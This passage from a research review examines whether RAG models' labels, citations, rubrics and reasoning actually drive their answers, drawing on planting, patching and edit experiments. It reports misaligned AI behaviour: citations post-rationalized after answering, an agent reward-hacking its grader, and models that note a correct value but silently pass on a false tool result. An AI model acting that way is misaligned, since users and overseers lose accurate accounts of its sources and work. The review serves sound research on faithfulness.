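Yan and colleagues relabeled whole groups of questions in Corrective RAG. Treating every "Correct" case as "Ambiguous" lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 53.2%, and treating every "Incorrect" case as "Ambiguous" lowered it to 54.4%. These are mild interventions, because an "Ambiguous" case keeps the original source and adds the other one. The change in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points although 18 answers have changed.

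A flip test would be especially informative for Self-RAG, the system that Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, built, because its labels can act in two ways. A single model reads each retrieved passage, writes a special token for "relevant" or "irrelevant", and then writes a candidate sentence for the answer. The token is therefore already in the text when the model writes the sentence. The system also uses the token's probability to choose among the candidates:

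score = probability of the sentence + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness

Here relevance is the probability of the "relevant" token divided by the combined probability of the two options, and the last two terms come from similar tokens that the model writes after the sentence. Suppose passage A yields a sentence with probability 0.5 and relevance 0.3, and passage B yields one with probability 0.4 and relevance 0.9. If the other terms are equal and w₁ is 1, B wins by 1.3 to 0.8, but A would win if B's relevance fell to 0.1. If w₁ is 0.1, A wins in both cases. Whether the label changes the choice can therefore depend on w₁. The token also affects the wording of the sentence, and setting w₁ to zero would isolate that effect.

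To test a label recorded in a prompt, the tester would reverse the label and leave the passage in place, so that only the label could change the answer. For a gate, reversing "relevant" removes the passage, and reversing "not relevant" restores it. Swapping an accepted passage for an unrelated one would also guard against leakage, in which the arrival of any text at all determines the answer. In each case, the tester would compare the share of answers that change after the edit with the share that change when the pipeline is rerun without one.

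### Reasoning before the score

Some labeling stages also output reasons. A *reranker*, which reorders retrieved passages by relevance, can write its reasoning before it scores them. Ingram and colleagues instead had their models give the label before the justification, so the justifications cannot have produced the labels.

Asking a model for reasons before its label can change the label. One of the prompts Alaofi and colleagues tested asked for an explanation before the score. It cut the share of passages that GPT-4 labeled relevant from 53% to 31%, close to the human judges' 33%, and raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 78%. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 79%. Yan and colleagues found that reasoning raised ChatGPT's accuracy at judging retrieved documents from 58.0% to 62.4%, but their small fine-tuned model, which writes no reasons, reached 84.3%.

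More reasoning does not always improve a model's agreement with human judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Zhang and Li's eight models, wrote 120% more reasoning before answering under rude prompts than under neutral ones, but agreed least with the judges under the rude prompts. The rude prompts also told the model not to bother with explanations, so tone may not be the only cause.

These comparisons show that asking for reasoning can change the label, but the different wording of the prompt may cause some of the change. To test the reasons themselves, the tester has to edit what the model wrote. If a reranker writes that the letter of 3 April "gives a leaving date" and then scores it 3, the tester could change the sentence to "gives no leaving date", leave the letter unchanged and have the model score it again. If the score stayed at 3, that would mean the model took it from the letter or had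 determined it before writing the reason.

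## Whether citations name the source the model used

Many pipelines attach a citation to each sentence of an answer, usually a bracketed number that points to a retrieved passage. A reader can open the passage and check whether it supports the sentence. The reader will probably also assume that the model took the sentence from that passage, which can be false even when the passage fully supports the sentence.

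### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one of those retrieved for the question.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

Ordinary citation checks cover only the second condition. To show why this isn't enough, Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The citation is faithful if the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it. If the model instead produces the answer from its training and then cites document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. The reader sees "Berlin [1]" in both cases, and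 can detect post-rationalization only if the model cites document 2, which mentions Berlin but doesn't support the answer.

The second condition makes this definition narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. If a model misreads a letter and cites it, the citation doesn't meet this definition, even though it correctly names the source of the mistake.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design. That is clearly right if the model had no documents when it answered, but if it had some, the later search could happen to find the passage it used.

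The definition has two testable consequences. Changing the relevant information in a cited document should either change the statement or force the model to get the original information from somewhere else. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Abbas and colleagues came close to testing the first with their value substitution, and Wallat and colleagues tested the second.

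### The planting test

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, an expanded version of the paper, illustrate the test with a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*:

1. The model answers from five retrieved passages. It writes "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The experimenters copy the cited words into another passage. Here they add "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
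3. They run the model again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. They check whether the model cites the altered passage for the same words. It now cites passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon text.

The copied words were usually a name or short phrase of about four tokens, too little to support the claim. The model was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia.

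| Passage that received the words | Cases | Same words in the new answer | Altered passage cited for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages exclude cases in which the copied words did not recur in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues write in summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This overstates the results, because 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited in a test designed to provoke such citations, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

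Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages contained the claim after all. For the 273 citations in the middle row, they ran the model with only the altered passage, and it produced the statement 57 times. With only the passages it had originally cited, it did so 111 times. The difference suggests that most altered passages did not contain the claim, but 111 out of 273 is surprisingly low for passages that had supposedly produced the statement. They suggest that the model's wording is unstable and that some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful.

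Before writing the answer, Command R+ also produces an intermediate output, a list of documents to cite. In 820 of 1,430 cases the answer cited every document on the list, and in 522 it cited only some of them. It cited a document outside the list in 12 cases and cited nothing in 76. The list therefore predicts well which documents the model will leave out, but less well which ones it will cite.

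### A control without planted words

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. To account for this, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control in which the passages are the same but nobody has planted anything:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, even though the article was still in the prompt.

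These are the attributable rates, in percentage points, when they counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the words:

| Dataset | Retrieved but not cited | From another question | Cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The first column is Khan and Bhuyan's main result. Its control rate is zero by design, because the model always chose the most probable token, so removing the planted words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer, which did not cite that passage. For passages from another question, they had to run the control, and the model and three others like it cited the unplanted passage in 17 of 7,625 cases. Rates are lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and uses web text where the other datasets use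 Wikipedia, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the original answer cited them, so when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the rate without planting was 100%. Without that baseline, the raw rates of 79% to 90% after planting would look like widespread post-rationalization. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 69 of 69 cases before planting and 58 of 69 after, an attributable rate of −15.9 points. The positive rates in the last column of the table come from the stricter count, where only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

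This selection effect does not explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for already cited passages, because they counted only citations attached to the same words.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures concern Natural Questions and retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The control changed nothing in this condition, so the second figure is not a corrected version of the first, and the gap between them has to come from other differences between the experiments.

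One difference between the two studies is the model, and another is how they chose the words to plant. Command R+ marks exactly which words a citation covers, so Wallat and colleagues could plant those words. Qwen2.5 doesn't mark them, so Khan and Bhuyan used the four consecutive words with the most characters, which may not include the answer.

The experiments also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues dropped cases in which the planted words did not recur. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case because, in their experiment, the words recurred in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. Recurrence therefore did not show that planting had any effect. If Wallat and colleagues had divided their 273 citations by all 702 cases instead of the 476 they kept, their 57% would have been about 39%. The different counting explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

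The citation format may explain some of the rest. Command R+ cited three passages per statement on average, so it could cite the altered passage without dropping the others, as it did in the Carl Weathers example. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the original.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. In doing so, they treat a rate under planting as a rate for ordinary answers. They also take a moved citation as a sign that the model wrote its answer first and found a source afterward, but the experiment doesn't establish that order.

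Suppose the housing office's model takes "four weeks" from the government page, then chooses its citation by searching for a passage that contains those words. If a tester plants "four weeks" in a page about boiler repairs, the citation may move there. Now suppose another model produces "four weeks" from its training, then searches for a passage that states the rule. It cites the government page, and the planted words don't change its citation. The test flags only the first model, even though that model did get its answer from the government page and the second did not.

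If a citation moves when the test changes which passages contain certain words, that is good evidence that the model assigns sources by matching words, and reason enough not to treat its citations as a record of what it used. But the test doesn't show whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's memory, because it never makes the two disagree.

Word matching will usually find the right passage, since a passage that supplies an answer normally contains the answer's words. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, when the four larger models took a value from the edited passages, between 85.7% and 99.5% of the cited answers pointed to a passage that contained it. Abbas and colleagues also estimated that Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 8.2% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan's figure of 14.0% for the same model measures something different, and the two groups of answers need not overlap.

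The planted text may also affect the answer. In the second run, the model writes a new answer with "Heath Ledger plays the" in the prompt, and those words could have helped to produce it. The cartoon passage would then have influenced the answer, and the citation would fail only because the passage doesn't support the claim. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

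Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because their prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and the altered passage contained the planted words. They did not read a sample of the moved citations to see how often this explanation fits.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it decided whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it used it. After the answer "Kampala", the model could write either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

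Their method was *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. Let d be the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop:

effect restored = (d after copying − d with unrelated document) / (d with relevant document − d with unrelated document)

A value of 0 means that the copied state made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the tendency to cite.

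The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks Uganda as something the document has already mentioned and relies on this match when it decides to cite. They had expected the state at the answer, "Kampala", to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, but that state was not among the strongest influences.

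The unrelated document lacked both the country and the answer, so there is some doubt about which one the model was matching. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have helped distinguish the two possibilities. The match is also between the document and the question, whereas the planting test copies words from the answer, so this result doesn't directly explain why planted words attract citations.

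Van Dort and Heuss also changed the strength of the parts of the model that influenced citing. Strengthening some of them by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening others to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and made the answers slightly less accurate. Citing is therefore at least partly separate from answering. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the two run in parallel, but they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so this is still a hypothesis.

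The main experiments had only one document, so the model had to decide whether to cite but not which passage to cite. On HotpotQA, which supplies several documents, strengthening the same parts raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to just 2.4%.

### Training for faithfulness

Developers now train many search agents by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also improves citations by comparing three such agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the agents were trained from. They turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages.

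| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the attributable rate, and a negative number is an improvement. Only R-Search's increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant. A null result is to be expected, because none of the rewards took citations into account.

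However, the experiment rules out only a large improvement. It could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and a seven-point drop would halve the original rate on Natural Questions. The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had been trained to search over several turns. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions and the original model to 37%, so the comparison covers somewhat different sets of answers.

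Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added rewards for the steps in between. Their method, VERITAS, trains a search agent that alternates between written reasoning and searches:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning reflects the retrieved text + 0.02 × answer follows from the reasoning

A separate model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments assessed whether the reasoning reflected the retrieved text. For the last term, a program checked whether the answer appeared in the reasoning just before it.

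The average score for reflecting the retrieved text across seven datasets was 69.3%, up from 60.8% for Search-R1, which used only the first term. The score for answers that followed from the reasoning rose from 80.8% to 87.0%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. The small gain in accuracy suggests that these rewards need not make answers worse.

In a version without the last term, Xu and colleagues compared applying the reward for reflecting the retrieved text from the start with phasing it in after the first pass through the training data. Applying it from the start raised the score for reflecting the text from 69.7% to 76.6% but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the agent learns to satisfy the reward without doing the task better.

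VERITAS uses "faithfulness" to mean something closer to groundedness. Its scores measure whether each step agrees with the one before it, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether changing a retrieved passage changed the reasoning. The same model supplied the reward for reflecting the retrieved text and graded the results, so part of that gain may come from the agent learning what the grader accepts. The agent doesn't produce citations, so the results cannot show whether this training would improve them.

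Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained the citations themselves. For a statement r, cited sentences E and the full supplied text C, their reward adds two quantities much like DeYoung and colleagues' scores for rationales. One is the drop in the statement's log probability without the cited text, and the other is the change in it with only the cited text (the hold). The sum simplifies to:

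reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Chuang and colleagues had a model propose up to ten citations for a statement it had already written, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer such citations. The two steps together raised the citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o graded the citations by whether the cited text supported the statement, so the higher score shows that the citations gave better support, not that the cited text had more influence on what the model wrote.

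The reward depends on the cited text's influence, but it shrinks when the model already knows the fact. Suppose the model gives the statement "the notice period is four weeks" a probability of 0.8 when it sees only the government page. If the probability without the page is 0.1, the reward is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the model remembers the rule and the probability without the page is 0.7, the reward is only about 0.13. The page could still score higher than every other candidate, so the reader would see the same citation in both cases. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, neither of the two quantities distinguished memory claims from passage claims well. The drop had an average AUROC of 0.59 and the hold 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5.

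Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing the model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. This could discourage word matching, but it would not penalize a model that remembers an answer and cites a passage that supports it. Wallat and colleagues suggest letting the model leave the citation out or name "model memory" as its source. To train a model to do that accurately, developers would need examples in which they know where the answer came from, and value substitution could supply some.

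## Whether editing a rubric, checklist or query changes the decision

A filled-in rubric allows a more exact test than a citation, because the decision should follow from the rubric by a fixed rule. If a rubric awards three points for an item, changing that item from true to false should lower the grade by three points. Somov and colleagues based the experiments in *Breaking the Chain* on this property.

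### Tasks with only one right answer after an edit

The tests use tasks in which a rule, C, turns the intermediate output M into the decision, so every edit to M has exactly one correct outcome. When a tester changes a sentence in a free-written paragraph, by contrast, someone has to judge what a faithful model would then decide. The rule also makes it possible to distinguish filling in a rubric wrongly from giving a grade that doesn't match the rubric, two faults that are easy to confuse.

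| Benchmark | Original input | Intermediate output | What C does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | A checklist of true/false items | Counts the items marked true |
| AVeriTeC | A factual claim, with questions and explanations | True/false answers to the questions | Turns the answers into "supported" or "refuted" |
| TabFact | A table and a statement about it | A query in a small formal language | Runs the query on the table |
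| CRUXEval | A short Python function and an input | A line-by-line trace of the variables' values | Works out the result from those values |

Somov and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each model first produced the intermediate output and the decision. The researchers then edited the intermediate output, placed it at the start of the model's reply as if the model had written it, and let the model add only the decision. The original input stayed in the prompt, so the model could ignore the edited text and decide from the input.

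In one RiceChem case, a student explained why each further electron is harder to remove from silicon. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. Researchers then changed one item, on how potential energy relates to ionization energy, from true to false. The model lowered its grade to 6, as it should have with six items marked true.

### A rubric worked by hand

Suppose a rubric has three items worth 3, 3 and 2 points. The model marks the first two true and the third false, and awards 6, which matches the rubric (3 + 3 + 0). A tester then changes the second entry to false and leaves the student's answer unchanged. The grade should fall to 3. If the model still awards 6, it probably took the grade directly from the student's answer, and a teacher who read the original entries as the explanation of the grade was mistaken.

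Somov and colleagues score such cases with two measures. Let Y be the decision before the edit, M\* the edited intermediate output and Y\* the decision after the edit:

F_ID = share of cases in which C(M) = Y

F_Strong = share of cases in which C(M) = Y and also C(M\*) = Y\*

"ID" stands for in-distribution, which here means that nothing has been edited. The case in which the model awarded 6 twice counts toward F_ID but not toward F_Strong. F_ID minus F_Strong is the share of cases in which the decision matched the original intermediate output but not the edited one.

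F_ID measures only agreement. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use a similar measure called schematic adherence for model judges that score several criteria and then give an overall verdict without a fixed rule for combining the scores. It is the share of the variation in verdicts that a formula based on the criterion scores accounts for. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports shares ranging from 10% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. A low share is a good reason to doubt that the criterion scores explain the verdict, but a high share shows only that the two agree.

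F_Strong can never exceed F_ID, so a gap between them appears even in a model that treats edited and unedited rubrics alike but is bad at adding up. If such a model applied the rule correctly to a random 63% of rubrics, F_ID would be 0.63 and F_Strong would be 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40. A useful third figure is therefore how often the decision matches the edited rubric, regardless of whether it matched the original.

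### Results on the four benchmarks

On three of the four benchmarks, the average gap was roughly 18 to 24 points. In the averaged detailed scores for RiceChem, the models' grades matched their own checklists in 63% of cases, the edited checklists in 58%, and both in 46%. The rate of matching fell by only about 6 points after the edit, so poor counting could account for much of the 18-point gap. On AVeriTeC, the figures were 70%, 55% and 46%. The rate fell more after the edit there, so poor application of the rule is a less convincing explanation.

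The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives the percentage of decisions that matched before the edit, after it, and both times:

| | Falcon-3 7B | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 76 / 72 / 55 | 63 / 71 / 52 | 70 / 77 / 64 | 83 / 83 / 70 |
| AVeriTeC | 87 / 83 / 76 | 72 / 41 / 31 | 81 / 74 / 59 | 45 / 12 / 10 |
| TabFact | 22 / 46 / 15 | 28 / 49 / 19 | 47 / 64 / 35 | 66 / 77 / 56 |
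| CRUXEval | 46 / 34 / 29 | 55 / 35 / 30 | 60 / 47 / 43 | 74 / 16 / 15 |

The gap on TabFact is small only because most models' verdicts seldom matched their own queries to begin with, so an edit could not reduce agreement by much. The verdicts of all four models in the table matched the edited queries more often than the models' own, most likely because many of the original queries were faulty and some edits replaced a faulty query with a working one.

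The size of the AVeriTeC gap is uncertain. For the same eight models, it averages 48 points in one set of results that Somov and colleagues report and 20 points in the scores for all twelve models. The benchmark is also small, with 178 claims compared with more than 1,200 cases each for RiceChem and TabFact.

Models seem to rely less on an intermediate output when they can do the task without it. Without a checklist, eleven of the models averaged 82% accuracy on AVeriTeC, where many claims concern public facts that a model may already have learned, but only 27% on RiceChem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Falcon-3 7B was one exception. It reached 93% on AVeriTeC without a checklist, but its verdicts still matched the edited checklists 83% of the time.

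The code traces show bypass most clearly. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time but the edited ones only 16% of the time. A model this capable can certainly multiply a changed value by two, so it must usually have worked out the answer again from the code. Somov and colleagues cite the traces as a case where larger models rely less on the intermediate output. The largest model fits that claim well, but Llama-3.1 70B followed the edited traces more often than the smaller models in the table, so model family may matter as much as size.

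### Repairing a checklist and spoiling one

The team introduced an error into each checklist the model had filled in correctly and replaced each incorrect checklist with the correct one. Models generally followed the introduced errors more readily than the corrections. This difference was clearest on RiceChem, smallest on AVeriTeC, and varied by model on TabFact. The Falcon models followed the errors more readily on all three.

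This is bad news for anyone who hopes to use the checklist as a control. A teacher who spots a wrong entry and corrects it may find that the grade stays where it was. The grade can also move for the right reason, as in a second answer about silicon. Qwen-3 8B had given that answer a 6, and when the team supplied the correct checklist, with two entries marked true, the model changed the grade to 2. (The paper describes the original checklist as supporting a 6, but it has only four entries marked true, so under the stated rule the first grade was already inconsistent with it.)

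The two kinds of edit are not directly comparable because they apply to different cases. A correction is possible only where the model has misread the student's answer. That answer is still in the prompt, and a model that grades from it rather than the checklist will probably misread it again. Corrections may also change several entries at once. To separate these explanations, the team could have corrupted a student's checklist, let the model grade with it, and then restored the original entries and had the model grade again.

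### Handing the rule to a program

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, the model still fills in the checklist, but it then passes the entries to a program that applies the rule C, and the program's result is the decision. On TabFact, the model passes its query to a program in the same way. Somov and colleagues then edit the checklist or query and test whether the model passes the edited version to the program.

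With this arrangement, the gap for the eight models fell to at most 3 points on AVeriTeC and 4 on TabFact. On RiceChem it fell to 2 points or less for the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but two smaller models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points because they had trouble copying the entries into the call. The starting gaps for AVeriTeC come from the eight-model results and are larger than those in the scores for all twelve models. Qwen-3 8B, for example, has a gap of 63 points in the eight-model results and 41 in the twelve-model scores.

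Somov and colleagues conclude that most of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, except in the code traces. The tool result doesn't establish this. Having a program apply the rule prevents the model both from misapplying it and from overruling the checklist, so the gap would close whichever had caused it. The figures before and after the edit are better evidence, and they support the conclusion much more for RiceChem than for AVeriTeC.

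Whatever caused the gap, the program makes the last step faithful, as code did for the middle step of Pehlke and Jansen's planning tool. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading for open-text legal answers, recommends this same arrangement, in which the model judges the individual items and code converts the points into a grade using a key that the examiner has set.

Editing a program reliably changes the decision only if the program itself makes the decision. If its result goes back to a model that writes the final answer, the model can disregard it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 cases in which models used tools for mathematics. When a model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, the model followed its own reasoning more than half the time.

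Nor does a faithful last step make decisions more accurate. These are the averages for all twelve models:

| | Accuracy, model gives the decision | Accuracy, program gives the decision |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | 40% | 30% |

On TabFact, the program runs whatever query the model writes, even a bad one. When the model gave the verdict itself, it could ignore a bad query and read the table. Badly formatted calls may account for some of the loss in accuracy, but ignoring bad queries evidently let the model get many answers right. A developer who removes that option gets an explanation that accounts for the decision, but on these benchmarks the decision is often worse.

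Even when code adds up the scores, a model could form an overall impression of an essay and score every criterion to match, so the scores would not be separate judgments. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve model judges by checking whether their scores on different criteria were still correlated after controlling for the quality of the essay. The average correlation was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters showed almost no halo effect in one set of essays and about as much as the models in another. An experimenter could test for the effect in a grading pipeline by rewriting the part of an answer that bears on one criterion and checking whether the scores on the other criteria change.

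### Stronger instructions

The second remedy was to tell the model to follow the intermediate output. One version of the prompt told the model that someone might have altered this output, and that it should follow the output over the original input wherever the two disagreed. A stronger version told the model to treat the output as the ultimate truth, even when it contradicted common sense.

For the eight models in the first set of results, average F_Strong under the strongest wording went from 0.34 to 0.36 on RiceChem, from 0.27 to 0.32 on AVeriTeC, and from 0.14 to 0.13 on TabFact. Somov and colleagues infer that the models were not simply confused about which source to trust.

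That inference holds up poorly for larger models. On AVeriTeC, three of them responded strongly to the same instructions:

| | F_ID and F_Strong, standard prompt | F_ID and F_Strong, strongest prompt | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.86 and 0.46 | 0.89 and 0.65 | 40 to 24 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 and 0.50 | 0.84 and 0.76 | 35 to 8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.81 and 0.59 | 0.88 and 0.75 | 22 to 13 |

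Changing the prompt's wording does not make the rule easier to apply, so these models could apparently already apply it under the standard prompt but often did not. Accuracy fell with the new wording, from 72% to 58% for Qwen-3 32B.

Unlike in the other three large models, F_Strong in Qwen3-235B fell on AVeriTeC under the strongest prompt, from 0.10 to 0.01, probably because the pattern-matching program that extracted answers failed to find the model's verdicts. Its measured accuracy under that prompt was 0%, which is unlikely when claims have only two possible verdicts. On RiceChem, where its answers were readable, the strongest prompt raised its F_Strong from 0.70 to 0.86.

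### Preference training

For the third remedy, the team trained two models by direct preference optimization. This method gives a model pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The scores after training are averages over three runs. For Qwen-3 8B they compare with its earlier scores as follows:

| | Accuracy before and after | F_ID before and after | F_Strong before and after |
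|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.86 | 0.52, 0.73 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.63, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.93 | 0.31, 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.46, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.19, 0.26 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.37 |

Training helped clearly on RiceChem and a little on TabFact and CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, the model became far more accurate and its verdicts agreed with its checklists far more often, but it was no more likely to follow an edited checklist. Checking only the agreement between verdicts and checklists would have suggested that training had made the checklists better explanations. The other model, Llama-3.1 8B, gained only 2 or 3 points of F_Strong on RiceChem and AVeriTeC.

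### When a model is right to ignore the edit

One objection to F_Strong is that it penalizes a model for disregarding a false intermediate step. In an example from Somov and colleagues, a Python function adds 1 to its input and returns twice the result. For an input of 3, the trace records an intermediate value of 4, and the answer is 8. They change the 4 to a 7, so a faithful model should answer 14. But 3 + 1 is still 4, so a model that answers 8 is right about the code. The same objection applies to a grader that looks at a false rubric entry, checks the student's answer and keeps the grade.

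This objection supports the model's behavior more than the rubric's value as an explanation, since the grade still didn't need the rubric. But it does limit what the test can establish about ordinary use, because a model might rely on its rubric whenever the rubric looks sound and abandon it only when an entry is plainly false. Its everyday grades would then depend on the rubric more than F_Strong suggests.

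If models rejected edits because they were false, they should follow corrections more readily than corruptions, since a corrected checklist is true. On RiceChem they followed corruptions more readily. This isn't conclusive, because a model that has misread an answer may take a true entry for a false one. Still, it is hard to attribute the grading results mostly to models catching errors. The objection that models were catching errors is much stronger for Qwen3-235B and the code traces, and for the three larger models that followed edited fact-checking checklists once prompted to.

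Editing a model's reply might also change its behavior merely because the reply now contains words the model would not have written. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open-weight reasoning models. The models did only modestly better than chance at detecting edits when the prompt warned them of possible changes, and no better than chance without a warning. They often missed even the deletion of the second half of their reasoning.

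Stronger models are better at recognizing inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, such as a preference for blockbuster games over indie ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 said the text was not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted, and never said this about text it had written. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. If a recent commercial model's decision doesn't change after an edit, that may therefore be partly a reaction to the tampering.

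Text edits can also overstate how much an answer depends on the stated steps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found this in small Qwen3 models by comparing text edits with changes to the models' internal states.

### Newer models and false tool results

Somov and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025, and switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. The closest test of newer models is in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), although it alters the output of tools instead of the model's own checklists. In one experiment, fourteen models used a program to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and the researchers replaced the program's result with one that was off by 1% to 100%, sometimes also reversing the sign.

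On average, the models gave the tool's false number as their answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was 33.5% on problems they could solve without the tool, so inability to solve the problems was not the main reason. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool but adopted 60.2% of the false results on problems it could solve. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.7% of the false results on problems it could solve. In a test with false search results, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of them overall, and 33% to 40% on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

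Yang and colleagues count adopting a false result as a failure, but Somov and colleagues would count it as faithful. A pipeline passes on every error in its intermediate outputs if it always follows them, and its log won't match its decisions if it corrects those errors silently.

The way a pipeline presents an intermediate output also affects whether a model uses it. The models adopted false calculations much more often when the numbers were presented as a tool's result than when the same numbers came from the user or appeared under a heading as background. A tester who pastes an edited value into a prompt may therefore get a different answer from the one the pipeline would give if its calculator returned that value.

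Reasoning before answering made the Qwen models less likely to adopt false tool results. For the largest model, it cut the adoption of false calculations from 37.9% to 19.2%. The models in *Breaking the Chain* might therefore have followed fewer of the false edits with reasoning switched on. But the written reasoning did not reliably predict the final answer. Some models questioned a tool's result, wrote down the correct value and then gave the user the false one without a warning.

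## Whether written reasoning drives the answer

A fixed rule turns a rubric's entries into a grade, so an edit to the rubric has one correct outcome. A chain-of-thought has no fixed format and no rule that turns it into an answer. Researchers have tested its role by planting a hint in the prompt, damaging the text of the reasoning, removing the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights, or replacing the model's internal states where it writes a step.

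### Idle reasoning and missing influences

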